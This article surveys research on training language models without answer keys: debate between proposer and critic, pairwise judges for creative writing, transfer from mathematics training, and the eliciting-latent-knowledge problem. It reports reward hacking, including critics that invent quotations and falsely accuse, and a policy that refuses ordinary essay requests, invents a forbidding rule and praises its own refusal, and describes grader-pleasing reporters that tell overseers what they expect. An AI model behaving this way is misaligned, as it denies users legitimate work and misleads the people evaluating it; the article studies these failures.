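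Kenton and colleagues also found that the gap between training and validation rewards was much smaller with a judge than with RLVR. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy that can fool the judge on even a few questions could learn to do so on almost any question.

### A weaker judge and a dishonest player

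In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without Bob, the policy exploited this judge faster than the stronger one. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice reply to his critique helped more, though her rebuttal had brought no benefit with the stronger judge. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary debate with the stronger judge.

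They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training with the ordinary judge overrode this instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about the same peak as before. An instruction in a prompt is easier to unlearn than a habit acquired in training, so this is weak evidence about a policy that is already deceptive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the method assumes both players are trying to win, and that such policies could instead collude to fool the judge.

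Researchers disagree about whether Bob, the critic, needs training. In preliminary DeepMind experiments, adding an untrained critic did not improve on the judge alone. But in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between improving both players and improving only the one who proposes answers. They simulated training by sampling many responses and keeping the best, and their tasks were programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Either the simulated training or the different tasks could explain the disagreement. They too found that longer debates made the judge harder to exploit.

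### When the critic exploits the judge

DeepMind's result depended on limiting Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising him for exceeding the limit. In early experiments without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured them for their length, and he won on nearly every problem. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

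Even with the limits, Bob used bold type and capital letters and nitpicked the wording of problems. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he soon learned to ignore this because his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected Alice. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, because the designer keeps only Alice's first answer after training. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. But a limit that prevents empty rhetoric may also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake.

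In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026), Wells, Velja and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which the critic did exploit the judge. They used a two-turn debate and a four-turn debate, in which the proposer replies to the critic and the critic then responds again. With a weak judge, both formats produced more accurate proposals than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than RLVR. In the four-turn debate, however, the judge began to reject far more correct proposals after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to use strong, emotional language to call every proposal inadequate. Sometimes it first agreed with the proposer, then attacked the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

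Accuracy kept rising anyway, probably because training compared each proposal's reward with the average for its group. If the judge accepts 10% of correct proposals and 2% of wrong ones, correct proposals still receive a higher average reward, and the policy learns to produce them. The training signal would disappear if the critic learned to defeat every proposal.

The table compares the main features of the two experiments.

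| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Unpublished, similar to the AIME | Harder part of the MATH dataset |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens per turn |
| Last word | Bob, or Alice in the longer debate | Critic |
| Debate runs | Four in the main comparison | One random seed |
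| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer than without debate | Fell sharply in the four-turn debate |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions.

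Wells and colleagues blame the protocol, which gives the critic the last word and no incentive to be honest. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same was true of Bob in DeepMind's main experiment. The much tighter limit on his critiques and the stronger judge probably helped. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the critic's exploitation developed more slowly. Each team changed the judge within its own experiment, but the two studies also differ in their policies, problems and limits on critiques, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

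### Questions without an answer key

Both studies used mathematics because the researchers needed correct answers to measure accuracy. Kenton and colleagues realized the game needed changing when accuracy collapsed in their early experiments. Without an answer key, a designer could still notice that Bob was winning nearly every debate, but could not tell whether a 100-word limit had solved the problem or hidden it.

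Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, which takes no part in training, as a substitute for the correct answers. This could reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not mistakes that both judges make. A designer could check the stronger judge only on questions that people can answer by other means.

For debate to work on such questions, true criticisms also have to persuade the judge more often than false ones. Kenton and colleagues tested this by using the answer key to train Bob. He learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but when they rewarded him for getting the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. In mathematics, Bob can at least point to a particular step. Persuading the judge may be harder when the dispute is about whether a historian has given enough weight to one cause of a war.

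In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with having a single model argue its case on programming, logic and mathematics problems. Debate improved the judge's decisions only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Nobody knows what that level is for questions about history or medicine.

Experts often know more than they can prove to an outsider. A doctor may rightly suspect a rare disease because she has seen the pattern many times, yet be unable to break the diagnosis into steps that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano regard this as a serious limit on debate, because the debaters have to rely on arguments that the judge can follow. If the only such argument for the right diagnosis is long and fragile, a prover-estimator debate would reject that diagnosis.

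A debate can reach the correct verdict and still influence the judge's view on a different question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can keep a good chance of winning while using small choices in its statements to convey information about something else. For example, a debate about whether a new airport is legal could reach the right verdict while one side mentions only the jobs the airport would create and the other only the noise. Every statement might be true, but the judge's view of whether the airport is a good idea would depend on which side chose its facts more skilfully.

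When people disagree about whether a right answer exists, the judge needs to decide which of two answers is better, not whether one is true. Barnes and Christiano switched to this question after finding that debaters could exploit uncertainty about whether a statement was true. A judge can also compare two poems this way, and a debater could show that one copies a published work or breaks its own metre. But once the debaters agree on such facts, the verdict depends on the judge's taste, and debate cannot establish whether that taste is right.

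## Creative writing judged by comparison

No fact determines whether a bedtime story about a lighthouse is good. A story judge's verdicts can therefore only match what certain readers prefer, whereas a proof judge's verdicts can match the truth. Researchers can find out which of two stories a reader prefers simply by asking, but readers differ, so the judge's designer has to choose whose preferences count.

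### Why comparing is easier than scoring

Suppose a judge scores eight stories about a lighthouse from 0 to 10. All eight are competent, so it gives each a 7. Because the rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from them. If the judge instead compares two of the stories side by side, it may choose the one with the livelier ending.

*UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models to write, argues that comparisons are also closer to how people judge writing and depend less on the difficulty of the prompt. For instance, a judge might score limericks lower than love letters, but this would affect two limericks equally. GRPO already compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so the greater benefit of comparisons here is probably that they make finer distinctions.

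A judge comparing stories may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which gives no ranking. It may also favour whichever story it reads first.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a judge they built at Alibaba. Given a prompt and two responses, it lists principles that suit the request, criticises both responses, and then scores each between 0 and 10. The policy's reward depends only on which response scores higher.

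The judge learned from about 10,000 pairs of responses to Chinese writing requests, each with a label for the better response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the first example critiques. Because it gave the higher score to the first response about 60% of the time, Jia and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs on which it matched the label both times. They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning. If S_c is its score for the preferred response and S_r its score for the other, its reward is

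+1 if S_c > S_r, 0 if S_c = S_r, and −1 if S_c < S_r,

with a smaller reward for a correct verdict by a margin of less than 2. This is ordinary RLVR, with the recorded preferences as the reference answers.

During training, the judge compares each response with a reference text. A fixed reference would become too weak as the policy improved, so Jia and colleagues pick one response at random from the policy's current group to serve as the reference. Responses that beat it get an advantage of +1, and the others get −1.

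Suppose the judge ranks a group of eight stories consistently. The story in place k beats 8 − k of the other seven and loses to k − 1. If the reference is one of those seven, the story's average advantage is

(8 − k)/7 − (k − 1)/7 = (9 − 2k)/7.

The best story averages +1, the fourth +0.14 and the last −1. These averages add up to zero, so the method does not need to subtract a baseline. However, a single update depends on which story is drawn as the reference. If it is the best one, no other story beats it, and the update discourages good and bad stories alike. Jia and colleagues therefore discard lopsided groups, keeping a group of 16 responses only if between 4 and 12 of them beat the reference.

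Each story is judged only against others in its group, so the average reward stays near zero however good or bad the stories become. If all eight are dull, the less dull ones still get +1. A designer therefore can't tell from the reward whether the writing is improving, and needs a separate evaluation.

### Two tests that disagree

Jia and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary reward model, which also learns from pairs but then scores each response by itself. They started from two models, Qwen3-32B without further training and a writing model that Alibaba had already trained on examples. The table shows scores on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on 211 user requests. The scores in the last column come from a reward model that they had trained on human-labelled responses to those requests.

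| Starting model | Reward | WritingBench | 211 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | separate scores | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | comparisons (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Alibaba's writing model | none | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Alibaba's writing model | separate scores | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Alibaba's writing model | comparisons (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

Training on separate scores gives better results on WritingBench, while training on comparisons gives better results on the other test. Jia and colleagues trust the other test, with good reason. Qwen3-32B trained on separate scores got the highest WritingBench score in the table, even though it had begun to produce largely unreadable text. It also appended long explanations of how well it had met the request, while Writing-Zero's were about a seventh as long.

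People judged only Writing-R1, on 166 prompts. They preferred it to its starting model on 47, preferred the starting model on 13 and saw no difference on 106. Against the model trained on separate scores, Writing-R1 won 28 times and lost 18, with 120 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The human test supports reinforcement learning for writing, but is weak evidence that training on comparisons works better than training on scores.

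The comparing judge was also less accurate than the ordinary reward model. On 1,036 creative-writing pairs, it agreed with the labels 57.5% of the time, against 64.7% for the reward model and 50% for guessing. It had learned from much less data, and Jia and colleagues had stopped its training early because of the compute it required. Gupta and Joshi mention a similar case, in which a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models but trained better policies. Both results fit their view that how easily a policy can exploit a judge's errors matters more than how often the judge errs.

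### Choosing the better response instead of writing one

A program can check whether a judge has picked the preferred response. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the same check to train the policy itself. The Baidu researchers turned about 20,000 labelled pairs from existing preference datasets into multiple-choice questions. The policy sees a prompt and two responses in random order, reasons about them and answers A or B. It earns a reward of 1 if it chooses the response with the better label and 0 otherwise.

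This rewards the policy for agreeing with whoever labelled the pair, and nothing it writes for a user affects the reward. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on these questions, the policy's responses stayed very short. They therefore added a second term to the objective:

E[1 if the choice matches the label, otherwise 0] + 0.1 × E[R(y | x)],

where R is an ordinary reward model's score for a response y that the policy has written itself. The second term uses only about 1,000 prompts, but it is the only part that rewards writing, and it brings back the learned judge that the multiple-choice format was meant to avoid.

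The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction following.

| Model | Before training | Reward model only | Mostly multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

One benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, accounts for nearly half of the first model's 3.29-point advantage over training with the reward model alone. On a creative-writing benchmark, the same model scored 75.65, compared with 69.52. Language models, not human readers, graded most of these tests. Zhang and colleagues checked that the policy had not simply learned to write longer responses.

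They also trained the first model on the same pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. This gave an average of only 33.77, so access to the labels does not by itself explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues think the policy learns what distinguishes a good response and uses this when it reasons before writing. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct does not reason before it responds, and its results fit this explanation. It gained only 0.50 points on average and did slightly worse on the creative-writing benchmark.

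Many people can tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write either. To choose between two finished stories, a reader may only need to spot a flaw in one of them, while a writer has to come up with an idea and sustain it to the end. Multiple choice also cannot reward a story that is better than both options. A training run with only the small reward-model term would show how much the questions contributed to the gains.

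### When the policy also fools the stronger judge

A designer who distrusts the training judge could check the policy with a more capable one, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggested for debate. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. In the experiment, at Meta and Yale, the large model gpt-oss-120b served as the reference judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to predict its scores. The smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training policies, which gpt-oss-120b evaluated on 1,000 new prompts.

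Some of the small judges gave a score at once, while others reasoned first, as they had learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. On a fixed set of responses, the two kinds looked similar. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning and 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning.

In training they behaved very differently. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges earned ever higher rewards from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Neither rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented it.

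With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the scores given by gpt-oss-120b, the experiment's measure of success, rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses of a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. Asked for an essay on good habits, it refused, made up a rule that forbade such essays, and added a note praising its refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to include a warning about the strategy, but the model still failed to detect it.

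The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares each model's responses with a baseline model's. On the creative-writing prompts, the policy had a win rate of 89.6%. Among the leading models, only o3 scored higher (92.4%), while DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. On the benchmark's other, harder prompts, the policy scored 39.1%. Policies based on two Qwen models did not do as well.

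*UniCreative* expects comparisons to reduce reward hacking, but they did not prevent it here. Liu and colleagues trained another policy with a reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs. In a group of G responses, the reward was

r(y_i) = (number of other responses that y_i beats) / (G − 1).

This takes many more comparisons than using a single reference, as Jia and colleagues do, and training took about six times as long as with separate scores. The policy scored 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the harder ones. It had learned to supplement the user's request with requirements that its own response met, which made the rival response look incomplete. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as part of the user's request.

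Imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning seems to have been essential to these results. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without this imitation, the policies fooled only the judges used to train them. A plausible explanation is that the small judges had copied gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its preferences, so a trick that fooled one of them also fooled gpt-oss-120b. This would not explain why the trick also fooled GPT-4.1, unless different models share some weaknesses.

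### Whose taste the reward follows

The small reasoning judges made little verifier error by the experiment's standard, because gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to the same refusals they did. The standard itself was at fault, because it defined a good story as one that gpt-oss-120b scores highly. That objective is well defined, and a program can apply it to any text, but it reflects one model's preferences, and few readers would accept a refusal as a story.

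Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, started instead from the taste of professional screenwriters, who compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations and chose the better one in each. Li and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair in both orders, and kept the roughly 1,400 pairs on which it agreed with the screenwriters both times. That is about a third of the pairs, and random verdicts would have matched on a quarter, so Gemini's judgments were evidently quite different from the screenwriters'.

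The judge that Li and colleagues trained matched human choices 68% of the time. Whether this is good depends on how often screenwriters agree with one another. If two screenwriters make the same choice 70% of the time, the judge predicts a screenwriter's choice almost as well as a colleague would, but if they agree 95% of the time, it is a poor substitute. Li and colleagues note that people who evaluate creative writing often disagree. The judge's training data also included pairs on which several leading language models agreed, so its choices do not reflect only the screenwriters' preferences.

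Training on a perfect record of readers' preferences can still produce writing that many of them dislike. Suppose 60% of readers prefer plain prose and 40% prefer lyrical prose. A plain story beats an equally good lyrical one 60% of the time, so it has the higher average reward. A policy that maximises this reward will write plain prose every time, and the other 40% of readers will never get the style they prefer.

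*走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes SpyRL, a method that requires no judgments of taste during training. Several copies of the model write a story from the same prompt, but one of them, the spy, sees a version with important parts missing. The copies then read all the stories and vote on which of them is the spy. Because the spy's identity is known, a program can check the votes by rule, and each copy loses reward for every vote against it.

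The developers asked ten doctoral students to judge 400 pieces of creative writing without knowing which model had written them. The students preferred SpyRL to the untrained model 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on another. They also preferred it to two other self-training methods, between 72% and 80.5% of the time. These results are much clearer than those for Writing-R1, although the developers ran the test themselves and ten students are a narrow sample of readers. The game also favors stories that seem complete, so a writer who leaves something unsaid on purpose, as many good short-story writers do, could attract votes as the spy.

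## Training on checkable questions and relying on transfer

Judges, debates and comparisons all supply a reward on the hard questions. A designer could instead give no reward there, train the policy only on checkable subjects such as mathematics and code, and hope that what it learns carries over to medicine, history or personal advice. That hope goes against a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Jason Wei. His *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* says that the ease of training a model to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

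This approach works only if the policy's skills transfer to questions that can't be checked, including habits such as breaking a problem into steps and checking for mistakes. Its honesty has to transfer too, because a policy that can work out an answer may still not report it when nobody can check.

### From mathematics to other kinds of reasoning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems alone, then tested it on other subjects. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model on the same problems, and also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table shows percentage scores before and after training.

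| Test | Qwen3-14B (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma-3-12B (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
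| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (recognising invented content) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Qwen improved at science, programming and planning in both studies. Gemma improved only slightly at mathematics and got worse on most of the other tests. The largest gain in the table, 55 points in planning, is the least trustworthy. The two teams measured 10.7% and 54.3% for the same model before training but nearly the same score afterwards, so most of the gain probably comes from how Huan and colleagues ran the first test. The teams also disagree about whether mathematical training helps or harms Qwen's ability to follow instructions and recognise invented content. In the later study, Qwen also became worse at using tools (30.9% to 22.7%) and less accurate on a test of when to refuse requests (74.0% to 66.3%).

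Imitation did more damage. When Huan and colleagues trained the model to copy a stronger model's solutions to the same problems, its HaluEval score fell to 2.3%.

Cheng and colleagues offer one explanation for both the gains and the losses. In their simplified model, the policy first chooses a strategy z and then carries it out. If training on problem x changes the strategy probabilities from π₀ to π, the probabilities on a new question x′ become

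π(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × [π(z | x) / π₀(z | x)]^c,

where c measures how much the model's internal features for the two questions overlap. Suppose a policy used to calculate half the time and recall a fact half the time, and training on a mathematics problem changes this to 90% and 10%. On a medical question with c = 0.5 where the policy also started at 50% each, the ratio of calculating to recalling becomes √(0.9/0.1) = 3, so the policy now calculates 75% of the time. This helps if the question is about a dose and hurts if it is about which organ produces insulin.

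To look for such shifts, they sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after training, and had a language model sort the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from the untrained model's 16, though the untrained model might have produced it in a larger sample.

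Transfer also depends on the training subject. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models separately on mathematics, programming, database queries and general reasoning, and calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each model on the other three subjects. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the base model. Training on mathematics helped the other subjects most, but mathematics gained least from training on them, and training on database queries lowered the mathematics result by 4.0 points.

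### From mathematics to open requests

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured transfer to conversation, which has no answer key, unlike science and planning tests. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm, changing only the prompts and the reward. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to those of a baseline model.

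| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Many subjects, reference answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on math improved conversation a great deal, but only about half as much as training on conversation did. Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. The 4-billion-parameter *General-Reasoner* model, which was trained on 46 times as many prompts with reference answers, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

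Transfer in the other direction was stronger. The policy trained on conversation, without reference answers, did as well on MATH-500 and HumanEval as the policy trained with an answer key. The reward model may give higher scores to sound reasoning. Alternatively, all these runs may mostly bring out abilities the base model already had, as random rewards seemed to do in an earlier Qwen model. In that case, the shared gains are little evidence of whether training on mathematics teaches a general skill.

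A language model assigned the conversation scores, so some of the advantage of training on conversation could come from exploiting that model's preferences. Longer or more heavily formatted answers don't fully explain the advantage, because the conversation policy still scored 77.0 and the mathematics policy 62.8 on a second benchmark that discounts length and formatting.

### Factual accuracy

Reasoning can help a model combine facts it has learned, but it cannot supply facts the model never learned. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* (April 2025) reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. According to figures reproduced by Willison (2025), the reasoning model o3 was more accurate than its predecessor o1 (59% against 47%) but also hallucinated about twice as often (33% against 16%). The smaller o4-mini was right 36% of the time and hallucinated 48% of the time.

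If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 gave no answer to about 37% of them and o3 to 8%. Ordinary RLVR encourages models to guess rather than leave questions unanswered, but the scores alone are not enough to establish that it caused the difference. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that training on outcomes also increased false statements in the models' reasoning.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with versions without the reasoning training. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on two sets of factual questions.

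| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | reinforcement learning only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |

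The models trained only by reinforcement learning often repeated themselves or gave a final answer that did not match their reasoning. MiMo may therefore still have retained many of the facts it failed to state. DeepSeek also trained DeepSeek-R1 on general requests, so R1's improvement is not clear evidence of transfer either.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (January 2026) described the question as still disputed for models with a full course of training. The newer HaluEval results, from October 2026, don't settle it because they cover two fairly small models from 2025, and HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise invented content, not how often it invents any. It remains unclear how much mathematical training has helped or harmed the factual accuracy of the leading models of 2026.

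### Carrying over the habit of saying "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tried to teach caution using only mathematics. They used o3-mini to make math problems unanswerable. In one original problem, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 upwards on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The altered version omits the words "beginning with 1", so the erased number cannot be determined. A policy with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

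One experiment replaced 10% of the training data with altered problems on which the model earned the reward only by answering "I don't know". This behavior carried over to factual questions. On questions such as where all aliens are located, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of the time, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Its mathematics scores fell by anywhere from 0 points on MATH-500 to 8 points on a set of competition problems.

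However, the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a policy that refused everything would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy on answerable mathematics questions but not on answerable factual questions. The labels were also imperfect, since about 13% of a sample of o3-mini's altered problems failed a manual check.

### Tasks that nobody can repeat

A policy can attempt the same mathematics problem thousands of times. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that being able to make repeated attempts matters as much as being able to check the result. His example is computer use, such as ordering goods through a website. A program can easily check whether the right order went through, yet models have improved more slowly at computer use than at coding. A thousand agents can each work on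 an identical copy of a piece of software, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. Developers therefore have to build imitation websites, which takes a lot of labour, though Patel expects AI to take over that work.

Nobody can build such a copy for an election, a lawsuit or a new company. The result may take years, and no one can rerun events with one decision changed to see what made the difference. GRPO would learn nothing from a campaign that happens only once, because there would be no other attempts to compare it with. Algorithms with a learned baseline can use a single attempt, but they learn little from it. A win or a loss carries at most one bit of information, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model may write millions of tokens before receiving that bit.

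Dwarkesh Patel also describes the opposing view, which he attributes to the leading laboratories, that practice on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach general skills. These include making a plan, recovering from mistakes and learning from new information within a session. Such a model would not need to practise elections, because it could study the district and adapt, as an experienced consultant does. Inefficient training would matter little, because the developer would pay for it once and billions of sessions would benefit.

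Laboratories have invested based on this view. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year. They also quote the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed that models trained on many kinds of checkable tasks develop reasoning-like strategies without being shown them.

According to Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is 90% confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years. His one fundamental uncertainty on long timescales is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

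The experiments above used small models and a tiny fraction of a large laboratory's training, so they cannot settle whether training on checkable questions improves answers to questions with no objective check. But they are evidence against the simplest optimistic view, that any checkable training improves everything.

Dwarkesh Patel expects models to learn from real work instead. At the end of a week, a user would give a thumbs up or down, and after a thumbs up the model would keep what it had learned. This makes human approval the reward again, and a user can approve a report containing a mistake that the user couldn't have seen, whether or not the model could have.

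### The honest reporter and the grader-pleasing reporter

In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to tell people what it knows when they can't check the answer. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions. To forecast well, it has to represent what is really happening in the room, including any tampering with the camera. The designer adds a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

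People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. An honest reporter translates the predictor's knowledge into words, while a grader-pleasing reporter works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The table shows where their answers differ.

| What happens | What a person concludes | Honest reporter | Grader-pleasing reporter |
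|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after clumsily taping a photograph over the lens | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake image | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

The first three cases can go into the training data, and both reporters earn the full reward on them. Adding more cases like these, however many, would not separate the two reporters. The fourth case has no reliable label, and if it is included, people will label it "Yes" and penalise the honest answer. Suppose people are fooled like this on 10 of 1,000 training questions. The honest reporter then earns 990 points and the grader-pleasing one earns 1,000, so training favours the second.

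The same problem can arise with a language model. Around 1980, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but bacteria turned out to cause many of them. Suppose a model of that time had been trained on medical questions that doctors could mark correctly, and had worked out the bacterial cause from case reports. Asked about ulcers, an honest model would answer "bacteria" and a grader-pleasing one would answer "stress", although both would have earned the same rewards in training. The blog Astral Codex Ten argues more generally that if the questioner makes no mistakes in training, the rewards don't favor the truth over what the questioner thinks is true.

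The skill has transferred in both cases, since both reporters draw on a model that has found the cause of ulcers. Results like those of Shi and colleagues do not distinguish the two either. Both reporters would refuse to say where all aliens are, since a grader also knows that nobody can.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they test each proposal by trying to construct a situation where it fails. A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not that it usually will. They find it plausible that ordinary training would produce the honest reporter, because the predictor already contains the knowledge, but they see no guarantee that it would.

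The most obvious remedy is to help people label harder cases by giving them extra cameras, or AI assistants that explain what is going on. People can then check more cases, but a grader-pleasing reporter can imitate a person who has this help. Its answers will still differ from an honest reporter's on any tampering that such a person would miss.

Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating the predictor's knowledge is simpler than imitating a person's reasoning. Whether it is simpler depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, a short program can find the diamond by searching every point. If its concepts are very unlike human ones, translating them could be more complicated than imitating a person. Penalising computing time has the same weakness. The honest reporter can reuse the predictor's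 work, but a difficult translation may still take longer than imitating a person who glances at the video.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A grader-pleasing reporter gives the same answer to every video that looks the same, while an honest one distinguishes real diamonds from faked images. The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random. Suppose 1,000 videos look identical, 50 of them hide a theft, and a person would put the chance of a hidden theft at 5%. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state to generate random numbers and report thefts in about 50 of the videos. Its answers vary as much as the honest reporter's, but on average it identifies only 2.5 of the 50 thefts. Requiring consistent answers would not help, since mistakes that many people share can also be consistent with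 each other.

Researchers could study the problem by training a model on medical questions marked by laypeople, leaving out every question the laypeople would get wrong, and then testing the model on the omitted questions. If it repeated the laypeople's misconceptions, it would have learned to please them. If it answered correctly, it might be reporting what it believes, or it might be imitating a doctor. A model imitating a doctor would fail on the questions that doctors get wrong.

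## Whether training needs an account of truth

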